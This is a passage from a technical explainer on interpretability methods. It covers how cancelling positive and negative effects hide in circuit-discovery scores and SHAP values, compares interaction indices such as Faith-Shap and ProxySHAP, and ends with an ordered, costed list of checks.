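A signed average near zero is also unstable, since a slightly different sample of prompts can reverse its sign. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, drew ten samples of prompts and scored the connections on each. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, 9.1% of the connections with a nonzero average were positive in some samples and negative in others. For a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. These percentages do not measure cancellation directly, because some of these connections may have strong effects that depend on the prompt, while others may have hardly any effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit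 Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also includes changes caused by resampling the prompts among the reasons to doubt that circuit discovery is reliable.

### Summing after the search

Keeping every position separate soon produces graphs that are too large to read. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces what activates a given feature, meaning a learned pattern such as cat eyes, at one position in an image generated by FLUX.1. At the resolution used, FLUX.1 processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. A typical graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes, because each contributing feature appeared once for every position where it mattered.

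Mazur and colleagues needed one node per feature, so they add up the positions, but only after their search for influential features has finished. The search starts with the features that contribute directly to the target. It then repeatedly selects the 50 most influential features whose own sources are still unknown and calculates those sources, up to a limit of 1,000 calculations. Adding up the positions afterwards makes graphs for image features about 12 times smaller. They explain that if they had done this earlier, a feature whose contributions cancel would never have entered the search, and neither would anything reachable only through it.

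Waiting until the end protects the search but not the finished graph. A feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another still ends up with a weak connection, and the last step prunes nodes with little influence on the target. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it did not appear to limit the cases they studied. They also store a map of where each feature was active, which readers can use to decide where to look for a cancelled effect, but it doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the target there.

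### Should a circuit include negative connections?

Once the sums are complete, a researcher still has to decide whether to rank the totals by their signed or their absolute values. A connection that helps the model give the right answer gets a positive score under the most common convention. A negative score means that the connection works against the right answer, as do the attention heads in GPT-2 that lower the logits of names. (Haklay and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so in their work helpful connections are negative. This makes no difference when they rank by absolute value.)

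The right choice depends on the purpose of the circuit, according to Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind. They define the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Their first metric, the circuit performance ratio, averages faithfulness over many circuit sizes, and higher is better. The second, the circuit-model distance, averages how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction, and lower is better.

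Including negative connections lowers a circuit's score on the first metric, so the benchmark ranks connections by signed score for this metric. On the indirect-object task, its usual method found circuits for Gemma 2 2B with an average faithfulness of 5.6, meaning they favoured the right name several times as strongly as the model itself did. These circuits identify what supports the behaviour, but they poorly describe how the model arrives at its actual output. For the circuit-model distance, the benchmark ranks by absolute score, so strong negative connections can also be included.

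Ranking by absolute score can overcorrect. Suppose a model's logit difference is the sum of contributions from six connections, $+10$, $-8$, $-7$, $+6$, $+5$ and $+4$, for a total of 10. A circuit may contain four of these connections.

| Selection rule | Connections kept | Total | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signed scores | 10, 6, 5, 4 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest absolute scores | 10, −8, −7, 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
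| Three highest signed, then the largest absolute | 10, 6, 5, −8 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ranking by absolute value selects both negative connections but omits two of the positive ones that offset them in the full model. Nikankin and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, and proposed the compromise in the last row. It fills a chosen share of the circuit with the connections that have the highest positive scores, then selects the rest by absolute value.

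The table below gives the circuit-model distance on the validation data for the absolute ranking, this mixed selection, and a third rule that keeps only connections whose sign is consistent across samples of prompts.

| Model and task | Absolute | Mixed | Consistent sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen 2.5, indirect object | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 2, indirect object | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
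| Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma 2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

Mixing nearly halved the distance for GPT-2 but helped in only three of the six cases, even though Nikankin and colleagues chose the share of positive connections separately for each case on the same data. For the final test, they combined mixing with integer programming, which searches for the best connected circuit as a whole instead of adding one connection at a time. On the test data, the combination beat the absolute ranking in four of the six cases, usually by a small margin. But in those four, adding the mixed selection to integer programming had left the validation score unchanged, so the gains probably came from integer programming. In the other two, mixing had improved the validation score, but the combination did worse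 than the absolute ranking on the test data. The evidence that mixing helps is therefore weak outside GPT-2.

More accurate scores for individual connections do not necessarily produce a better circuit either. Mueller and colleagues also selected connections by their exact effects, measured one at a time with activation patching. For Qwen on the indirect-object task, this gave a distance of 0.49, compared with 0.15 for edge attribution patching. They used fewer prompts for the exact measurements because these are slow. But they also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together, and building a circuit removes nearly all of them.

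Negative connections are needed to explain a model's mistakes. Haklay and colleagues tested gender bias with sentences about a doctor and a nurse in which "she" refers to the doctor but Llama 3 answers "nurse". Small circuits often gave the correct answer, and the biased answer became more common as the circuits grew. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components influence both answers, though they did not examine which. A researcher who kept only the connections that favour the correct answer would get a circuit without the bias and learn little about where the bias comes from.

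The rule that requires a consistent sign has the most uneven results. On the validation data, it improved the circuit performance ratio in all six cases but increased the circuit-model distance in four of them, making it more than ten times as large for Qwen on the indirect-object task. Nikankin and colleagues introduced the rule because an unstable sign may mean that a score is mostly noise. But a connection that reliably helps with some prompts and hurts with others can also have an average near zero and an unstable sign, so the rule discards it too. This does little harm if the goal is to find connections that support a behaviour on every prompt, but reproducing what the model does on each prompt may require the connections with mixed effects.

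## Which checks reveal a cancelled effect, and what do they cost?

A near-zero score for a single prediction can mean that the feature had no effect or that its effects cancelled. To find out which, an analyst can split the score into parts, look at the marginal contributions behind it, or ignore the score and change the feature. Most of the computation goes to model evaluations, each of which is one run of the model on one input. The interventional value function averages over references, so with 100 references, one value of $v(S)$ generally takes 100 evaluations.

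### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values separate a feature's own effect from its interactions with each of the other features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, define the value for features $i$ and $j$ as

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S),$$

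$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S).$$

The term $\nabla_{ij}(S)$ is the amount by which the presence of $j$ changes the marginal contribution of $i$. The formula averages this amount over the sets of other features and gives half to each of the two. What remains of the SHAP value counts as the main effect:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Phi_{ij}.$$

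For the earlier function $m = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ at $(1, -1)$, with independent features that average zero, $\nabla_{12} = -2 - 1 + 1 + 0 = -2$, and half of this is $\Phi_{12} = -1$. The main effect of feature 1 is $0 - (-1) = 1$, so the interaction values show that feature 1 scores zero because its main effect of $+1$ cancels its interaction effect of $-1$.

The split between main effect and interaction depends on the reference, as the score does. With the single input $(-1, 1)$ as the reference, feature 1 has a main effect of $+6$ and an interaction share of $-4$. With $(-1, -1)$ as the reference, it has a main effect of $-2$ and no interaction.

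For an arbitrary model, exact interaction values require $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, but decision trees allow a faster method. Lundberg and colleagues used their tree algorithm to calculate the ordinary SHAP values for a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. Interaction values take two passes of the algorithm per feature, which would take about 16 seconds at the same speed. The algorithm fills in missing features using the numbers of training cases in each branch instead of chosen references, so its split can differ from the interventional one.

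SHAP interaction values can also cancel, because each is itself an average over sets. Consider

$$h = -x_1 + 3x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_3 - 6x_1x_2x_3$$

at $(1, 1, 1)$, again with independent features that average zero. Feature 1 contributes $-1$ when it joins first, $+2$ when it joins second and $-1$ when it joins last, for a SHAP value of zero. The presence of feature 2 raises feature 1's contribution by 3 if feature 3 is absent and lowers it by 3 if feature 3 is present, so $\Phi_{12} = 0$. By symmetry $\Phi_{13} = 0$, which leaves a main effect of zero too. All the interaction values for feature 1 are zero, yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would move the output from $-1$ to 0.

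### Higher orders and competing indices

The full decomposition introduced earlier avoids this problem. For $h$, it lists a main effect of $-1$, two pairwise interactions of $+3$ and a three-way interaction of $-6$. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million terms in total.

Several indices report interactions only up to a chosen order. The $n$-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg are ordinary SHAP values at $n = 1$, SHAP interaction values at $n = 2$, and the full decomposition at $n = d$. An index that stops early distributes the higher-order interactions among the terms it reports, which changes those terms. For the earlier function $x_1 + 3x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, -1)$, SHAP interaction values give feature 1 a main effect of $+1.5$ and two pairwise shares of $-0.75$ each, in place of the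 full decomposition's main effect of $+1$ and three-way share of $-1$.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an example of how much the indices can differ. Up to 11 people work on a task. A person working alone earns nothing, while a larger group earns 1 unit per person, minus 0.2 for every pair because some pairs don't cooperate. When all 11 work together, the gain and the loss are both 11, so the payoff and everyone's Shapley value are zero.

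| Method | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | not reported |
| SHAP interaction values | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Full decomposition | 0 | 1.8 |

The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person only what they would earn alone and assigns everything else to the pairs, where it cancels. Faith-Shap uses a weighted regression to choose the values for people and pairs that best reproduce the payoffs of all possible groups. Its values are close to the gain of 1 per person and the loss of 0.2 per pair, which is why Tsai and colleagues prefer it. It reproduces the payoffs well except for a person working alone, who earns nothing but receives 0.95. The full decomposition is exact for every group, but few readers could make sense of its 2,036 nonzero terms, which include $-3$ for each group of three, $+4$ for each group of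 four and $-11$ for the whole team.

A "main effect" is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst names the index. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interactions above order $n$, then $n$-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of that order all give the same interventional result. The three indices agree on $m$, for example. If two of these indices disagree by more than their estimation error, the model has interactions above order $n$.

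Scoring sets of features jointly can also hide a cancelled effect. Harris and colleagues describe a game in which a player adds 1 when joining the empty set or any single player, but subtracts 1 when joining a pair. The player's ordinary Shapley value is 1/3. Its joint Shapley value, which also accounts for players arriving in groups, is zero because half of the player's weight falls on joining the pair.

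### What trees and approximations make feasible

Exact decompositions are practical for models that are sums of many small parts. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of two trees, one using features 1 and 2 and the other using features 3, 4 and 5. Decomposing the model as a single function of five features requires 31 averages, but decomposing each tree separately requires only $3 + 7 = 10$, because no interaction involves features from both trees. Their R package, glex, does this for xgboost's boosted trees and for random planted forests. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of features that interact within a tree.

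For other models, sampling reduces the number of evaluations needed. Tsai and colleagues counted how many it took to estimate pairwise interactions with an average squared error below 0.001. For 15-word film reviews, Faith-Shap took 887, Shapley-Taylor 2,781, and the index behind SHAP interaction values 3,960. Evaluating every set of words would have taken 32,768. Some of Faith-Shap's advantage may come from the estimators, since the study used regression for Faith-Shap but sampled feature orders for the other two.

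A sample that is too small can create spurious interactions as well as hide real ones. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among $k$ features. When they estimated the value function from too few data points, spurious lower-order effects appeared. For $k = 3$, these disappeared with enough data. For $k = 7$, they could reliably detect the interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. An analyst could easily mistake a spurious main effect and a spurious interaction of opposite sign for a real cancellation.

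Language models have far more inputs. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found that additive methods gave separate positive scores to "never" and "fails" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and missed that the two words work as a double negative. SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction indices. It assumes that only a few interactions are large, and chooses which words to mask to find them without testing every combination.

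*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides some support for that assumption, as it also found that only a small fraction of interactions were large. Among other methods, it recommends the Sparse Möbius Transform, which searches directly for the terms of the full decomposition. But Kang and colleagues report that this transform fails in practice because it amplifies noise, so they switched to Fourier coefficients.

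With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 evaluations. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced that number roughly tenfold by training boosted trees to predict the language model's output from the set of unmasked inputs, then extracting the interactions from the trees. On four data sets, the resulting explanation predicted the model's output under random masking about 15–25% better than an additive explanation, and removing the inputs it identified changed the output over 20% more than removing those the additive explanation identified.

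ProxySPEX relies on the subsets of a large interaction usually having large effects too, which was true more than 80% of the time in two tasks. A cancelled feature partly breaks this pattern. For $m$ at $(1, -1)$, Fourier coefficients split the same effect in yet another way. The coefficient is zero for feature 1 alone, 1 for feature 2 alone and $-0.5$ for the pair, so feature 1 shows up only in the pair. A tree can still find feature 1 by splitting on feature 2 first, since feature 1 then has opposite effects in the two branches.

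*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves on both steps with ProxySHAP. It extracts interactions from the trees much faster, and can estimate what the trees failed to learn and add it back. On 54 data sets, including language and image models, it had lower errors than earlier estimators with both few and many evaluations. It also works with more than 1,000 features. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it gave better explanations than two rival methods using between 1,000 and 100,000 evaluations.

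The correction isn't always worth making. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, because its error grows quickly with the number of features and the order of the interaction. For CLIP, it took about ten times as long without improving the result. But without the correction, a pair of features scores exactly zero if they never occur on the same path through a tree. Such a zero is weak evidence that there is no interaction, because the trees may have missed it.

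### The spread of marginal contributions

An analyst can check whether effects cancelled by looking at the marginal contributions before averaging them, without identifying the interaction. In the 11-person task, a person adds 1.8 when joining one other person and $-1$ when joining ten. The Shapley value of zero is an average of these and the values in between.

To sample a marginal contribution, the analyst draws a set of features to keep and a reference for the rest, then runs the model twice, once with the feature's actual value and once without it. Software that estimates SHAP values from random feature orders already computes these differences, so saving them requires no extra model runs. For feature 1 of $m$ at $(1, -1)$, with features that are $+1$ or $-1$, on average half of these samples are 0, three in eight are $-2$ and one in eight is $+6$.

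These samples reveal cancellation across references as well as across sets. Their signs are better evidence of cancellation than their variance, because references with different values cause some variation even in a purely additive model. The spread also doesn't show which other features are involved, and a small sample can miss a large effect that occurs only with a rare combination.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. The average prediction was 0.24, but for a light level of 320 at hour 10 the prediction was 0.01. Light contributed $+0.16$ if it joined first and $-0.24$ if it joined second, which average to a SHAP value of only $-0.04$. The hour contributed $+0.01$ if it joined first and $-0.39$ if it joined second, for a SHAP value of $-0.19$. The cancellation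 ratio of these marginal contributions is 0.8 for light and 0.05 for the hour.

They also propose a more formal measure of what a single score leaves out, called the Shapley residual. It treats each set of features as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two sets that differ by one feature. For feature $i$, each edge that adds $i$ gets the marginal contribution of $i$, and every other edge gets zero. Corner values are then fitted by least squares so that their differences match the edge numbers as closely as possible. The fitted difference between the full set and the empty set is the Shapley value of $i$, and the Shapley residual is the part of the edge numbers that the fit can't match.

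The residual is zero if and only if feature $i$ makes the same marginal contribution to every set. With two features, the residual's length is half the difference between the two contributions. Feature 1 of $m$ contributes $+1$ and $-1$, so its residual has length 1. Feature 2 contributes $-1$ and $-3$, so its residual also has length 1, although its contributions don't cancel. In the office example, light and the hour both have residuals of length 0.20. A large residual is therefore good evidence of interaction but not of cancellation, so the analyst still has to check the signs of the contributions.

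Residuals can also help find the features involved. The residual of a group is the sum of its members' residuals, and it is zero if the group doesn't interact with anything outside it. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, features 2 and 3 generally have nonzero residuals separately but a residual of zero together, which shows they interact only with each other. With the conditional value function, correlation in the data also produces residuals, even if the model is a plain sum.

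The exact calculation needs the value function for every set of features, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues warn that people may find residuals hard to interpret, and they did not test whether residuals help users make better decisions.

### Changing the feature directly

The simplest check is to change the feature and run the model again. Kumar and colleagues describe an admissions rule based on gender $g$ and department $u$, where men have $g = -1$ and everyone else has $g = 1$:

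$$g + u - 2gu .$$

The rule admits an applicant if the result is above zero. At $(1, 1)$ the result is 0, so the rule rejects the applicant. The SHAP values of gender and department are also both zero there if the two features are independent and each has mean zero. Changing $g$ to $-1$ raises the result to 2, so the rule admits the applicant. This one extra evaluation proves that gender matters to this decision.

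The test also distinguishes models with identical scores. At $(1, 1, 1)$, every feature has a SHAP value of 1 in both $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. But adding 1 to $x_2$ raises the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 2.

It is best to try several values, since the output may be the same at two of them. For instance, $x^2$ is the same at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Even with several values, changing one feature alone can miss a dependence, as it does for the earlier switch classifier at $(1, 1, 1)$.

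The remedy is to repeat the change under several settings of the other features. Individual conditional expectation curves do this by taking those settings from each case in a data set. For $m$, adding 1 to $x_1$ changes the output by $-1$, 1 or 3 when $x_2$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, which reveals both the effect and its change of sign.

If changing a feature changes the output in even one setting of the other features, the function depends on that feature. If the output never changes, the analyst has ruled out an effect only in the settings tried. With 20 yes-or-no features, the other 19 have 524,288 possible settings. Settings taken from real cases are the most useful ones to try first.

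### An order for the checks

The costs below are for one prediction from a model with 20 features, using 100 references wherever the check needs the value function.

| Check | Model evaluations |
|---|---|
| Change the feature alone, to 5 new values | 5 |
| Compare 6 values under 50 settings of the others | 300 |
| Sample 1,000 marginal contributions | 2,000 |
| Calculate one feature's main effect and its 19 pairwise interactions | 4,000 |
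| Calculate exact SHAP interaction values, residuals or the full decomposition for any model | about 105 million |

The fourth check takes little compute because the lowest-order terms of the full decomposition involve only small sets. For one feature, computing them means evaluating the value function on the empty set, the 20 single features and the 19 pairs that include the feature.

For tree models, SHAP interaction values are cheap enough to calculate at the start. Otherwise, a sensible order is:

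1. Change the feature alone. If the output moves, the feature matters at this input, whatever its score.
2. If the output doesn't move, repeat the change under other settings, starting with real cases that resemble the input.
3. To find out why the score is near zero, sample the marginal contributions. Large values of both signs indicate cancellation. If nearly all of them are close to zero, cancellation is an unlikely explanation.
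4. If there is cancellation, calculate the main effect and pairwise interactions to find the features responsible. Then add the main effect to half of each interaction and compare the total with the SHAP value. For feature 1 of $h$, the total is $-1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 2$ and the SHAP value is 0, so higher-order interactions must account for the missing $-2$. SHAP interaction values can't give this warning, because they always add up to the score.
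5. If the gap is large, look for higher-order interactions, with an exact decomposition for shallow trees or very few features and with a method such as ProxySHAP for larger models. Then repeat the direct test, changing the feature together with the ones that the method has identified.
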